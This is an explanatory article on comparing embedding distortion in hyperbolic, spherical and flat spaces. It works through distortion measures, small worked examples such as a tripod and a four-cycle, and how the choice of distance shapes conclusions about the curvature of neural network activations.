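# Comparing embedding distortion in hyperbolic, spherical and flat spaces to test the geometry of neural representations

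## Flat, spherical and hyperbolic space, and how distortion is measured

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, and researchers studying the network treat each list as the position of a point. Points for related inputs often lie close together, and the whole set may form a recognizable shape, such as a ring or a tree-like structure. One way to identify the shape is to reproduce the distances among the points in flat, spherical and hyperbolic space (which has the opposite curvature to a sphere) and measure the error in each. Researchers often take a lower error in a curved space as evidence that the network's representation is itself curved, but whether this inference is sound depends on details of the fit that cannot be seen from a single error figure.

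### From activations to a distance matrix

An activation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that one layer of a network produces for one input. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations at a layer as a table with one column of numbers per token. Each layer adds its output to the column it receives, so the same token has a different activation at each layer.

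*From Layers to Networks* (2026) arranges one layer's activations for N inputs as N rows of D numbers each. The straight-line distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. Computing this distance for every pair gives the distance matrix, an N-by-N table with zeros on the diagonal and each distance entered twice. A thousand input sentences give 499,500 pairwise distances.

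The matrix keeps the distances between items but not their coordinates. Rotating or shifting all the activations together leaves every distance unchanged. Representational similarity analysis, an established method for comparing networks, also uses only the pattern of pairwise dissimilarities, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

Here, an embedding places the N items as points in a chosen space so that the distances between them match the distance matrix as closely as possible. (Machine-learning papers also use the word for an item's vector, as in "word embedding".) The space usually has far fewer dimensions than the activations, which makes some error hard to avoid.

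### Curvature

The three spaces differ in how a circle's circumference depends on its radius r. On a flat plane, the circumference is 2πr. On a sphere of radius 1, with r measured along the surface, it is 2π sin r, so circles around the north pole grow until they reach the equator, then shrink to a point at the south pole, where r = π. In the hyperbolic plane, the circumference is 2π sinh r, where sinh r = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2, and it soon grows exponentially.

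| Radius r | Sphere, 2π sin r | Flat plane, 2πr | Hyperbolic plane, 2π sinh r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.629 |
| 1 | 5.29 | 6.28 | 7.38 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 18.85 | 62.94 |

Hyperbolic space is associated with hierarchies because both grow exponentially. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017) notes that a regular tree with branching factor b has (b + 1)bˡ⁻¹ nodes at level l. For b = 2, that is 3 nodes at the first level and 1,536 at the tenth. Spread evenly around a circle of radius 10, those 1,536 nodes would be about 0.04 apart in flat space and about 45 apart in hyperbolic space. The contrast holds in higher dimensions too, since the volume of a ball of radius r in n dimensions grows as rⁿ in flat space and roughly as e⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ʳ in hyperbolic space.

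Each of these spaces has a curvature given by a single number, which is 1/R² for a sphere of radius R, zero for flat space and −1/R² for hyperbolic space. R is the radius of curvature, and the formulas above use it as the unit of length. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* that hyperbolic space becomes flatter as R grows. Dhingra, Shallue and colleagues (2018) note in *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* that hyperbolic spaces of the same dimension differ only in their curvature constant, which sets the length scale.

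A fit in hyperbolic space can therefore make almost no use of the curvature. At r = 0.1 the three circles in the table are nearly the same length. The effect of curvature depends on the dimensionless radius, which is the distance of the points from the origin divided by R. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026), an audit of hyperbolic vision-language models, calculates how far sideways distances exceed their flat values as points move outward. The excess reaches 10 percent at a dimensionless radius of about 0.76, or 0.84 in the coordinate that the audit uses. If the points lie well inside that radius, a low error is not evidence of negative curvature. As R grows without bound while the points stay fixed, the fit approaches an ordinary flat fit.

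### Distances in the three spaces

Flat space of d dimensions, written E^d, has the familiar distance

d(x, y) = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Spherical space, S^d, is the surface of a sphere. Its points are vectors of length 1 with d + 1 coordinates, and the distance between two of them is the angle between the vectors in radians:

d(x, y) = arccos(x · y).

No two points on this sphere are more than π apart. For a sphere of radius R the angle is multiplied by R.

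Hyperbolic space, H^d, has two coordinate systems in common use. In the Poincaré ball, each point is a vector u of d numbers with length below 1, and

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))).

Here ‖u‖ is the ordinary length of u, and arcosh is the inverse of cosh r = (eʳ + e⁻ʳ)/2. The denominator approaches zero near the edge of the ball, so two points there can have almost the same coordinates and still be separated by a large hyperbolic distance.

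In the hyperboloid, or Lorentz, model each point has d + 1 coordinates. The first is positive and equals √(1 + x₁² + … + x_d²), so only d of them are free. The distance is

d(x, y) = arcosh(x₀y₀ − x₁y₁ − … − x_dy_d).

The Poincaré ball and the hyperboloid are two sets of coordinates for the same hyperbolic space, much as two map projections show the same Earth. In *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry*, Nickel and Kiela (2018) convert hyperboloid coordinates to ball coordinates by dropping x₀ and dividing the remaining coordinates by x₀ + 1. They prefer the hyperboloid for fitting because its distance formula avoids the fraction that makes the Poincaré version numerically unstable, and they use the ball for pictures. Any difference in error between a Poincaré fit and a hyperboloid fit of the same distances therefore comes from the computation rather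 than the geometry.

Two points that each lie a distance of 1 from the origin, in perpendicular directions, are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart in flat space, 1.27 apart on the unit sphere and 1.51 apart in hyperbolic space. The two hyperbolic points have coordinates (0.462, 0) and (0, 0.462) in the ball, and (1.543, 1.175, 0) and (1.543, 0, 1.175) on the hyperboloid. Both distance formulas give 1.51. If the points are instead 5 from the origin, the flat distance is 7.07, while the hyperbolic distance is 9.31, close to the length of 10 for the path through the origin. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a tree, in which the shortest path between two siblings runs through their parent.

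### Three measures of error

Let δ be the original distance for a pair of items and f the distance between the same two items in the fitted space. De Sa and colleagues define two of the measures in general use:

- Worst-case distortion is the largest value of f/δ over all pairs, divided by the smallest. A perfect fit scores 1.
- Average distortion is the mean of |f − δ|/δ over all pairs. A perfect fit scores 0.

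The third measure, stress, comes from psychometrics. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Shepard and Kruskal in the 1960s and defines the common normalized form as √(Σ(f − δ)² / Σδ²), again with 0 for a perfect fit. Some authors omit the square root, which changes the values but not the ranking of fits. Kruskal's own version measures only how well a fit preserves the order of the distances, so two papers that report "stress" may have computed different quantities.

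The measures can rank two fits differently, even with three items. Suppose A and B are 1 apart, and C is 4 from each. These distances can be reproduced exactly in a flat plane but not on a line, E^1. The table compares two ways of placing A, B and C on a line.

| | Original | A, B, C at 0, 1, 5 | A, B, C at 0, 0.67, 4.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance AB | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Distance AC | 4 | 5 | 4.33 |
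| Distance BC | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Worst-case distortion | | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| Average distortion | | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Stress | | 0.174 | 0.101 |

In the first placement, the ratios f/δ are 1, 1.25 and 1. Worst-case distortion is therefore 1.25/1, average distortion is (0 + 0.25 + 0)/3, and stress is √(1/33), since the squared original distances add up to 33. In the second placement, every distance is off by the same amount, 1/3. The ratios are 0.67, 1.08 and 0.92, so worst-case distortion is 1.08/0.67, average distortion is (0.33 + 0.083 + 0.083)/3, and stress is √(0.333/33). No placement on a line beats the first on worst-case or average distortion, and none beats the second on stress, so the best fit in E^1 depends on the measure.

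The measures give different results because they weight errors differently. Stress squares absolute errors, so the single error of 1 in the first placement counts for more than three errors of one third. Long distances tend to dominate stress, because the same percentage error is larger in absolute terms on a long distance. Average distortion divides each error by its own distance, so an error of one third counts four times as much on AB as on AC. Worst-case distortion depends only on the two most extreme ratios, so one pair of nearly identical items that the fit places too far apart can determine the score, even among half a million pairs.

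Average distortion and stress also depend on scale. Doubling every distance in the first placement leaves worst-case distortion at 1.25 but raises average distortion from 0.083 to 1.17 and stress from 0.174 to 1.27. Smelser and colleagues show that this can make stress comparisons misleading. They uniformly enlarged or shrank three layouts of the Iris dataset, a standard set of flower measurements. By choosing the scales, they could produce every possible ranking by stress, and at large scales a random scatter of points had the lowest stress of the three.

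In flat space, enlarging a layout preserves its shape, so a difference in overall scale is easy to correct. De Sa and colleagues point out that hyperbolic embeddings, by contrast, are not scale-invariant. Multiplying the target distances by a constant before the fit and dividing the fitted distances by it afterward is equivalent to choosing a different curvature, and can change the error substantially.

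### The inference from distortion to curvature

The practice of comparing spaces by their distortion grew out of work on graphs and word hierarchies. This work began in 2017, when Nickel and Kiela made hyperbolic embeddings of WordNet, a database that orders nouns from general to specific. Dhingra and colleagues extended the approach to running text a year later. In 2019, *Learning Mixed-Curvature Representations in Product Spaces* combined curved and flat factors in one space, on the principle that an embedding's quality depends on how well its geometry matches the structure of the data.

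In *Beyond Euclidean*, a position paper on large AI models, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) embedded three artificial graphs of 96 nodes each in six-dimensional spaces and reported the average distortion.

| Space | Tree | Cycle | Ring of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| E^6 | 0.1036 | 0.1042 | 0.1060 |
| H^6 | 0.0454 | 0.2356 | 0.0736 |
| S^6 | 0.1440 | 0.0011 | 0.1365 |

He and colleagues conclude that the space with the most suitable geometry gives the least distortion: hyperbolic for the tree and spherical for the cycle. (For the ring of trees, a product of H^3 and S^3 did slightly better than H^6, at 0.0686.) Here the structure of each graph was known in advance. With activations the structure is the unknown, and the argument has to run the other way:

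1. The spaces under comparison have the same number of dimensions.
2. The fit in each space is the best that is possible there, by the chosen measure.
3. The fit in one space has lower distortion than the fits in the others.
4. Therefore the representation has the curvature of that space.

The first premise rules out cases where a space has lower distortion only because it has more dimensions, as the plane would compared with the line in the example of A, B and C. For trees, though, flat space does poorly even with many more dimensions. For example, He and colleagues found that a 96-node tree had less distortion in four hyperbolic dimensions than in fifty flat ones.

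The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. De Sa and colleagues describe a construction that embeds any tree in the hyperbolic plane with arbitrarily low distortion, provided the scale can be chosen freely and the arithmetic is precise enough. H^6 contains the hyperbolic plane, so the tree's error of 0.0454 is well above the lowest possible there. Either the scale was fixed or the optimizer stopped before reaching the best embedding. The ranking for the tree still holds, because a better hyperbolic fit would only widen the gap. But if the spaces had closer errors, a shortfall of that size could reverse the ranking.

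The conclusion also needs careful wording. When the distances in the matrix are straight-line distances between activations of D numbers, E^D reproduces them exactly, because the activations are already points in E^D. Calling the representation hyperbolic can then only mean that a hyperbolic space of few dimensions describes the distances more compactly than a flat one does. That would be worth knowing about a network, although He and colleagues know of no conclusive study linking distortion to model performance. Even with this narrower meaning, the step from the third line to the fourth rests on the unstated assumption that distances with no curved structure behind them would not have produced the same ranking.

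## Four points fitted in each space: why curvature can change distortion

Any three distances that satisfy the triangle inequality fit a flat plane exactly. In two or more dimensions, four points are therefore the smallest set on which flat and curved spaces can differ in error. Four points are also few enough that the best fit can be found by hand. The errors below are worst-case distortions.

### The tripod

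The tripod is the smallest tree with a branch. Its root is at distance 1 from each of its three leaves. Any two leaves are 2 apart, because the only path between them runs through the root.

Let u, v and w be vectors of length 1 pointing from the root toward the three fitted leaves. The squared length of u + v + w is 3 + 2(u·v + v·w + w·u). This cannot be negative, so at least one of the three dot products is −1/2 or more. Since cos 120° = −1/2, two of the leaves lie in directions at most 120° apart, in any number of dimensions.

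Let M be the largest ratio of fitted to original distance and m the smallest. In flat space, those two leaves are each at most M from the root, so they are at most √3 M apart. Their original distance is 2, so they are also at least 2m apart. So M/m ≥ 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, and adding dimensions does not lower this bound. Placing the three leaves at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with the root at its center, achieves it.

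Directions at a single point behave the same way in curved space, so the 120° limit still holds. What changes is the length of the third side. If the edges have length r and the radius of curvature is 1, the distance d between leaves is given by

- flat space: d = √3 r
- hyperbolic space: sinh(d/2) = (√3/2) sinh r
- spherical space: sin(d/2) = (√3/2) sin r.

For r = 1, the target distance between leaves is 2. The leaves are 1.73 apart in flat space, 1.79 in H^2 and 1.63 on the unit sphere, so the distortions are 1.155, 1.12 and 1.22. When the edges are five times the radius of curvature, the hyperbolic leaves are 9.71 apart against a target of 10, and the distortion drops to 1.03.

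Longer edges reduce the distortion because the shortfall stops growing. For large r, the hyperbolic formula gives d ≈ 2r − ln(4/3), so the direct path between two leaves is only about 0.288 shorter than the path through the root. The distortion is then roughly 1 + 0.144/r, which approaches 1 as r increases.

The distortion never equals 1. In an exact fit, the distance between leaves A and B would equal the distance from A to the root plus the distance from the root to B. The root would then lie on the shortest path from A to B, and likewise on the shortest path from A to C. But shortest paths in flat, spherical and hyperbolic space cannot branch as paths in a tree do, so B and C, which are equally far from the root, would have to be the same point.

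*Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (Katsman and Gilbert, 2024), mainly an audit of baselines, uses the same tripod to motivate hyperbolic embeddings. It states in a figure caption that H^2 can preserve all the distances, but its appendix supports this only as a limit. With the edges held at length 1, the distance between leaves goes from √3 at zero curvature toward 2 as the curvature K goes to minus infinity. (The last formula in the appendix omits an inverse cosh that is needed to get either limit.) The leaves are 1.79 apart at K = −1 and 1.94 apart at K = −25, but no finite curvature makes the distance exactly 2.

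More leaves make the flat fit worse. By the same argument, k leaves around one root have a distortion of at least √(2(k − 1)/k) in flat space, which is 1.34 for ten leaves and approaches √2 as k grows. In hyperbolic space, the distortion can still be as close to 1 as desired if the edges are long enough.

### The four-cycle

The second figure is a ring of four points W, X, Y and Z. Neighbors are 1 apart, and opposite points (W and Y, X and Z) are 2 apart.

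The four points fit exactly on the equator of a sphere. When they are evenly spaced, each is a quarter turn from its neighbors and a half turn from the opposite point, so the ratio of embedded to original distance is the same for every pair. On a sphere of radius 2/π, the equator has length 4 and the distances match without rescaling.

Flat space cannot do this because the squares of a quadrilateral's two diagonals never add up to more than the squares of its four sides (the quadrilateral inequality). If w, x, y and z are the position vectors, in order around the quadrilateral, the sum for the sides minus the sum for the diagonals is ‖w − x + y − z‖², which is never negative. In a fit of the four-cycle, each side is at most M and each diagonal is at least 2m, so 8m² ≤ 4M². The distortion M/m is therefore at least √2 ≈ 1.414, which a square achieves.

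The inequality also holds in hyperbolic space, although the proof is different. Let N be the midpoint of the diagonal WY. In a flat triangle WXY,

|XN|² = ½|WX|² + ½|XY|² − ¼|WY|².

Hyperbolic triangles are thinner than flat triangles with the same sides, so in hyperbolic space |XN|² is at most the right-hand side. The corresponding bound holds for |ZN|². The triangle inequality gives |XZ| ≤ |XN| + |NZ|, and hence |XZ|² ≤ 2|XN|² + 2|NZ|². Substituting the two bounds gives

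|XZ|² + |WY|² ≤ |WX|² + |XY|² + |YZ|² + |ZW|².

So no hyperbolic fit, in any number of dimensions, has a distortion below √2. None has a distortion of exactly √2 either, because that would require equality at every step, and the bound on |XN|² is an equality only when W, X and Y lie on one line. X would also be equally far from W and Y, so it would sit at N. Z would sit at N for the same reason, but X and Z should be 2 apart.

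The distortion of a hyperbolic fit approaches √2 only as the square shrinks and becomes nearly flat. For a square whose corners are at distance r from the center, the distortion is the side length divided by r. The earlier example of two points in perpendicular directions gives the side lengths. At r = 1, the distortion is 1.51 in hyperbolic space and 1.27 on the unit sphere. At r = 5, the hyperbolic value is 1.86, and it tends to 2 as the square grows.

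### The dimensionless radius

In both figures, the effect of curvature depends on the dimensionless radius, the size of the figure relative to the radius of curvature R:

ρ = r/R = r√|K|,

where r is the distance of the points from the center of the figure. Edges of length 5 at curvature −1 and edges of length 1 at curvature −25 both have ρ = 5, and they give the same distortion. The table shows how the distortion changes with ρ for the symmetric tripod and the square. The flat values are 1.155 and 1.414 at every size.

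| ρ | Tripod, hyperbolic | Tripod, spherical | Four-cycle, hyperbolic | Four-cycle, spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.154 | 1.155 | 1.415 | 1.413 |
| 0.5 | 1.144 | 1.168 | 1.442 | 1.383 |
| 1 | 1.119 | 1.225 | 1.513 | 1.275 |
| π/2 | 1.090 | 1.500 | 1.609 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 1.030 | none | 1.861 | none |

(The last row has no spherical values because no two points on a sphere are more than πR apart.)

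For small ρ, the tripod's distortion differs from its flat value by a fraction of about ρ²/24, and the square's by about ρ²/12. At ρ = 0.1 both differences are below 0.1 percent and would be hard to detect by comparing errors.

Hyperbolic space looks the same from every point, so moving a figure away from the origin doesn't change the distances between its points. A tiny square 5R from the origin is still almost flat. Researchers who report a dimensionless radius should therefore center the fitted points first, so that the radius reflects the size of the figure rather than its distance from the origin.

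### Trees of any size

The tripod's behavior extends to every finite tree, even if its edges have different lengths. Sarkar (2011) proved in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane* that for any ε > 0, such a tree can be embedded in H^2 with worst-case distortion of at most 1 + ε. The embedding preserves edge lengths exactly, up to a common scale factor, so any error is in the distances between vertices that are not neighbors.

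The construction starts at the root and works outward. At each vertex, it assigns every edge its own cone of directions, with a gap between neighboring cones, and places the next vertex inside the cone. If the edges are long enough, everything further along that branch stays inside the cone too. Sarkar then shows that the direct distance between points in two different cones is shorter than the path through the vertex by less than a constant ν, which depends on the gap but not on how far away the points are. This constant corresponds to the 0.288 in the tripod.

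A path through many vertices can lose up to ν at each one. To keep the total loss small relative to the path's length, the theorem requires every edge to be longer than ν(1 + ε)/ε after scaling. This requirement is conservative. With three edges at a vertex and R = 1, ν is at least 1.10, so guaranteeing a distortion of 1.03 requires edges of length about 38, while the tripod alone reaches that distortion with edges of length 5.

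A numerical fit may fall short of the theorem if it lacks a free scale or enough precision. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) increases the curvature, which has the same effect as lengthening the edges. De Sa and colleagues calculate that coordinates need about d bits to represent a distance of d in hyperbolic space, compared with about log d bits in flat space. Their embedding of WordNet needed almost 500 bits per number in two dimensions, but only 32 in ten. *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) reduces the distortion by separating the branches more widely, and obtains the extra precision with arithmetic that still runs on graphics processors.

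In flat space, any tree with a vertex where three or more equal edges meet has a distortion of at least 1.155, because it contains a tripod. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (2026) states the classical result that a complete binary tree of depth h has a distortion of at least a constant times √(log h), even with unlimited dimensions. This bound grows without limit, but very slowly. Going from depth 10 to depth 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.73, while the number of vertices goes from 2,047 to a number with more than 300 digits. The result follows from work by Bourgain, and Linial and Saks later gave another proof. The paper also proves an upper bound that grows at the same rate, for a wider family that includes these trees.

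With few dimensions, flat space does much worse, as a volume argument shows. Take a complete binary tree of depth h with unit edges, and scale its fit in E^d so that the smallest ratio is 1 and the largest is D. The 2ʰ leaves are then at least 2 apart, so balls of radius 1 around them do not overlap. All these balls lie inside a ball of radius Dh + 1 around the root. Comparing volumes gives

2ʰ ≤ (Dh + 1)ᵈ.

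In the plane, this makes the distortion at least 3.1 at depth 10 and at least 51 at depth 20. In six dimensions, the same inequality gives no useful bound at depth 20. The advantage of hyperbolic space for deep trees is therefore largely limited to low dimensions, and the gap between hyperbolic and flat space can be far larger in two dimensions than in twenty.

### Long cycles

The ranking of hyperbolic and flat space reverses for cycles. *Curvature and Representation Learning* (Weber and Nickel, 2018) pairs each space with a characteristic type of graph: cycles with spherical space, trees with hyperbolic space and grids with flat space. For cycles, it cites a lower bound from Verbeek and Suri's *Metric Embedding, Hyperbolic Space, and Social Networks* (2016), which shows that embedding an n-node cycle in hyperbolic space gives a distortion of at least a constant times n/log n. In flat space,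 the same cycle can be embedded with a distortion that stays bounded as n grows.

The bound needs a condition on scale, which neither Weber and Nickel nor the abstract of the original paper gives. A regular polygon with 1,000 corners has a distortion of 1.57 in the flat plane, and a sufficiently small copy in H^2 has almost the same distortion. If the sides of the hyperbolic polygon instead have length R, opposite corners are only 11.6R apart when they should be 500R apart, and the distortion is 43. The circumference of a hyperbolic circle grows exponentially with its radius, so the diameter of a long loop with n sides of fixed length grows only with log n.

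*Quantitative measure equivalence between amenable groups* (2020) proves a version with the scale made explicit. For a cycle of 2n points, suppose that no fitted distance is more than b times the original, with b ≥ 1. Then the smallest ratio of fitted to original distance is at most

(4δ log₂(bn) + 4 + 2b)/n,

where δ measures how thin triangles are in the space and is proportional to R. If the largest ratio is 1, the distortion is at least n/(4δ log₂ n + 6), which gives the n/log n growth. If the whole cycle shrinks, however, the largest ratio falls along with the smallest, and the inequality no longer forces a large distortion.

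Miller, Kobourov and Huroyan (2022) note in *Browser-based Hyperbolic Visualization of Graphs* that square lattices and cycles can both be embedded with a low, constant error in flat space but not in the hyperbolic plane.

The condition on scale also matters for the 96-node cycle that He and colleagues fitted, which had more than twice as much average distortion in H^6 as in E^6. With a free scale, the hyperbolic fit could have shrunk until its error was arbitrarily close to that of the flat fit. As with their tree, the H^6 figure is therefore not the lowest distortion possible in hyperbolic space.

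## Choosing which activations and which distances to fit

The tripod and the four-cycle came with their distances given. Activations come as coordinates, and the researcher chooses how to turn them into distances. This choice can decide the result before any fitting begins. Take four activations at the corners of a flat square, each at distance 1 from its center, and measure them in five ways:

| Distance | Neighboring corners | Opposite corners | Ratio | Surface that fits exactly |
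|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | E^2 |
| Angle at the center, in radians | 1.57 | 3.14 | 2 | S^2 |
| Shortest path along the sides | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2 | S^2 |
| Square root of that path | 1.19 | 1.68 | 1.41 | E^2 |
| Effective resistance | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | H^2 |

Effective resistance treats each side as a 1-ohm resistor. If the curvature is free, only the ratio of diagonal to side matters. For a square, this ratio is √2 in the flat plane, more than √2 on a sphere and less in the hyperbolic plane. The same four activations can therefore fit best in flat, spherical or hyperbolic space, depending on the distance used.

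### Items, layers and averages

The items can be whole inputs, with one activation each, to test how inputs relate to one another, or the tokens within a single input, to test how those tokens relate. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how tree-like the distances were among the tokens of each prompt, one layer at a time, in ten open-weight models. They left out text that the models generated, because its length and correctness vary from model to model. They warn that their measure is sensitive to tokenization, the prompt template, normalization and the choice of distance.

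Activations can also be recorded at several points within each layer. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded six activations per transformer block in the language models GPT-2 and LLaMa. In their plots, the outputs of the attention and feed-forward components (the two main parts of a block) occupied separate regions. Activation vectors also grew longer from layer to layer. A distance matrix that pools layers or components may therefore reflect these differences more than any relation among the inputs.

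If the items are whole inputs, researchers need a single activation for each input. They can use the last token's activation, which in these models is the only one computed from the entire input, or average over tokens. Averaging removes some structure and exposes other structure. Ning and colleagues averaged GPT-2's activations over texts and layers separately for each position, and found that the averages traced a helix as position increased. The helix comes from the vectors that GPT-2 adds to encode each token's position. A fit to those averages would describe these position vectors and capture little of the texts' content.

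Averaging a word's activations over many contexts has a similar drawback. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) plotted the activations of the word "die" from different sentences in BERT, an early transformer. The activations fell into separate clusters for different meanings. Their average would lie between the clusters, where the word's actual activations may never fall.

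### How many points

Any n activations with straight-line distances fit flat space exactly in at most n − 1 dimensions. *nSimplex Zen* (2023), a method for reducing dimensions, relies on this standard result. It holds because subtracting the first activation from the others leaves n − 1 difference vectors, which span at most n − 1 dimensions. A thousand activations of 4,096 numbers each therefore fit E^999 with no error. A comparison in six dimensions needs far more than seven activations, because seven always fit E^6 exactly.

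The comparison tests how well each space preserves the distances between activations in few dimensions, not whether the activations lie on a curved surface. Activations spaced around a circle lie on a curve, but their straight-line distances fit E^2 exactly. Distances measured along a sheet of paper also fit E^2, even after the sheet is bent into a half-pipe.

### What each distance builds in

Straight-line distance depends on both the length and the direction of each activation, and flat space with enough dimensions can always fit it exactly. Angular distance ignores length, and spherical space with enough dimensions can always fit it exactly, because the angles between D-dimensional vectors are distances on the unit sphere S^(D−1).

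There is a good case for ignoring length. In Llama-style models, each attention or feed-forward component receives its input only after a normalization step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write this step as

RMSNorm(h) = √D · h/‖h‖,

which gives every activation the length √D and so places it on a sphere of that radius. This does not guarantee that S^6 will beat H^6. A narrow cluster on a large sphere is nearly flat, and a sphere of many dimensions has room for tree-like arrangements.

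Angles also depend on the origin. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 11 degrees apart, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), makes them 180 degrees apart. Centering leaves straight-line distances unchanged, but the decision whether to center matters when fitting angles.

Many researchers use the cosine dissimilarity, 1 − cos θ, instead of the angle θ. It equals half the squared straight-line distance between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1, and it can break the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the dissimilarity is 0.29 between neighbors and 1 between the first and last. No space can reproduce these values exactly as distances, because 1 is more than the sum of the other two.

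Graph distances are meant to measure distance along a curved surface rather than along straight lines that cut across it. The researcher links each activation to its k nearest neighbors and adds up the lengths of the links along the shortest path between two items. The results depend heavily on k. With k = 1 and no ties, the graph contains no loops, so the distances within each connected piece are exactly those of a tree, whatever the activations look like. If k is large enough to link every pair, graph distances equal straight-line distances.

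A few stray links between points can also badly distort the result. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, sampled 1,000 points from a noisy circle, linked each to its 15 nearest neighbors and then added 10 random links. The random links greatly changed path distances but only slightly changed effective resistance, which depends on every route between two points. For data with noise in many dimensions, they recommend effective resistance or diffusion distance, which compares where random walks from two points end up.

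They were looking for loops, though, and a distance that is good at detecting a loop may still be a poor guide to curvature. In its basic form, effective resistance equals path length on a tree, where there is only one route between any two nodes. On a loop, current flows both ways around, which shortens the longer distances most. This is how the square in the table came to fit the hyperbolic plane. (Damrich and colleagues use a corrected form, which gives different values.)

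The last candidate is distance after a learned linear map. The best-known example is Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* presents it as a way to find tree structures in the vectors of language models. The probe multiplies each word's activation by a matrix, trained so that the squared distances between words match their distances in the sentence's parse tree. A footnote in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that the training data still contains the trees, although converting them to distance matrices obscures them.

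A tree-like fit after such a map is therefore partly a result of the training. Testing on new sentences helps, as does comparing the map with an untrained one. Coenen and colleagues made this comparison for a map trained to separate word meanings. With all 768 dimensions, the trained map scored 71.3 percent and a random one 70.7. With 16 dimensions, the scores were 65.3 and 61.0, so training mattered more when the map compressed the activations.

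### Square roots and squares

Taking the square root of every distance lets the tripod fit in flat space without distortion. The distance from root to leaf stays at 1, and the distance between leaves falls from 2 to √2. With the root at the origin of E^3 and the leaves at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each leaf is 1 from the root and any two leaves are √2 apart, as required. These distances can also be fitted exactly in H^3 and S^3, with slightly different angles between the leaves. With the original distances, the distortion was at least 1.155 in E^3 but could be made arbitrarily close to 1 in H^3.

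Coenen and colleagues prove that the same construction works for every tree. They give each edge its own perpendicular direction and place each node one unit from its parent in that direction. Two nodes m edges apart are then separated by m perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras their straight-line distance is √m. A companion note by PAIR, a Google research group, extends this to an edge of any length w by taking a step of √w. Coenen and colleagues also show that for every power p below 2, there is some tree that no flat space can fit so that tree distance equals straight-line distance raised to the power p.

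The square roots of the distances among any finite set of hyperbolic points also fit a flat space exactly, and the fitted points lie on a sphere in that space. The exact fit follows from a result in *Crofton formulae and geodesic distance in hyperbolic spaces* (Robertson, 2013), which shows that the distance between two hyperbolic points is proportional to the measure of the set of hyperplanes separating them, much as the distance between two nodes of a tree is the number of edges separating them.

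Behind both results is a theorem of Schoenberg, which *Distance Geometry in Quasihypermetric Spaces. III* (2008) states. The square roots of a finite set of distances fit flat space exactly if and only if

Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ηᵢ ηⱼ ≤ 0

for all real weights ηᵢ that add up to zero. This condition is called negative type. Doust and Weston (2007), in *Enhanced negative type for finite metric trees*, credit Hjorth and colleagues with proving a strict form of it for finite trees. For hyperbolic space, Lyons (2014), in *Hyperbolic Space Has Strong Negative Type*, credits a 1967 paper by Gangolli.

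The exact fits take many dimensions, 95 for a tree of 96 nodes, so curvature may still help in six dimensions. But whether activations look like a tree can depend on whether the researcher squares the distances. Squaring the straight-line distances among the origin and three perpendicular unit vectors gives exactly the tripod's distances, which hyperbolic space fits best. The structural probe and its hyperbolic successor, the Poincaré probe, both use squared distances. Squaring can also produce distances that no space can fit exactly. Three evenly spaced points on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, which violate the triangle inequality.

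### Scale and rank

When the curvature is fixed, rescaling the distances can change which space fits best. For example, a tripod whose leaves are 1.8 times as far from each other as from the root can't quite fit in flat space without distortion. The table gives the lowest stress of any symmetric placement of this tripod in the plane, with the hyperbolic curvature held at −1.

| Distance from root to leaf | Stress in E^2 | Stress in H^2 |
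|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

When the tripod's edges have length 0.1, hyperbolic and flat space give about the same distortion. At length 1 hyperbolic space gives less, and at length 5 it gives more because it pushes the leaves too far apart. Dividing all distances by the largest one, a common preparation step, tends to hide curvature because it makes the figure small. It shrinks the original tripod's edges to 0.5, where H^2 gives barely less distortion than flat space.

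Fitting only the order of the distances avoids the problem, because rescaling, squaring and taking square roots all leave the order unchanged. Kruskal's original stress worked this way. But the tripod can then no longer be used to tell the spaces apart, because its order requires only that the leaves be farther from each other than from the root, and points in a flat plane can satisfy that.

With more leaves, the order becomes informative again. In *Geometry of Similarity Comparisons*, Tabaghi, Peng and colleagues (2020) count how many leaves can all be at least as far from one another as from the root. The maximum is six in the flat plane, with the leaves at the corners of a hexagon, while the hyperbolic plane has no maximum. The sphere has the same limit as the flat plane, so this test cannot distinguish those two. The limit grows exponentially with dimension, so ruling out flat space takes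 many more points in higher dimensions.

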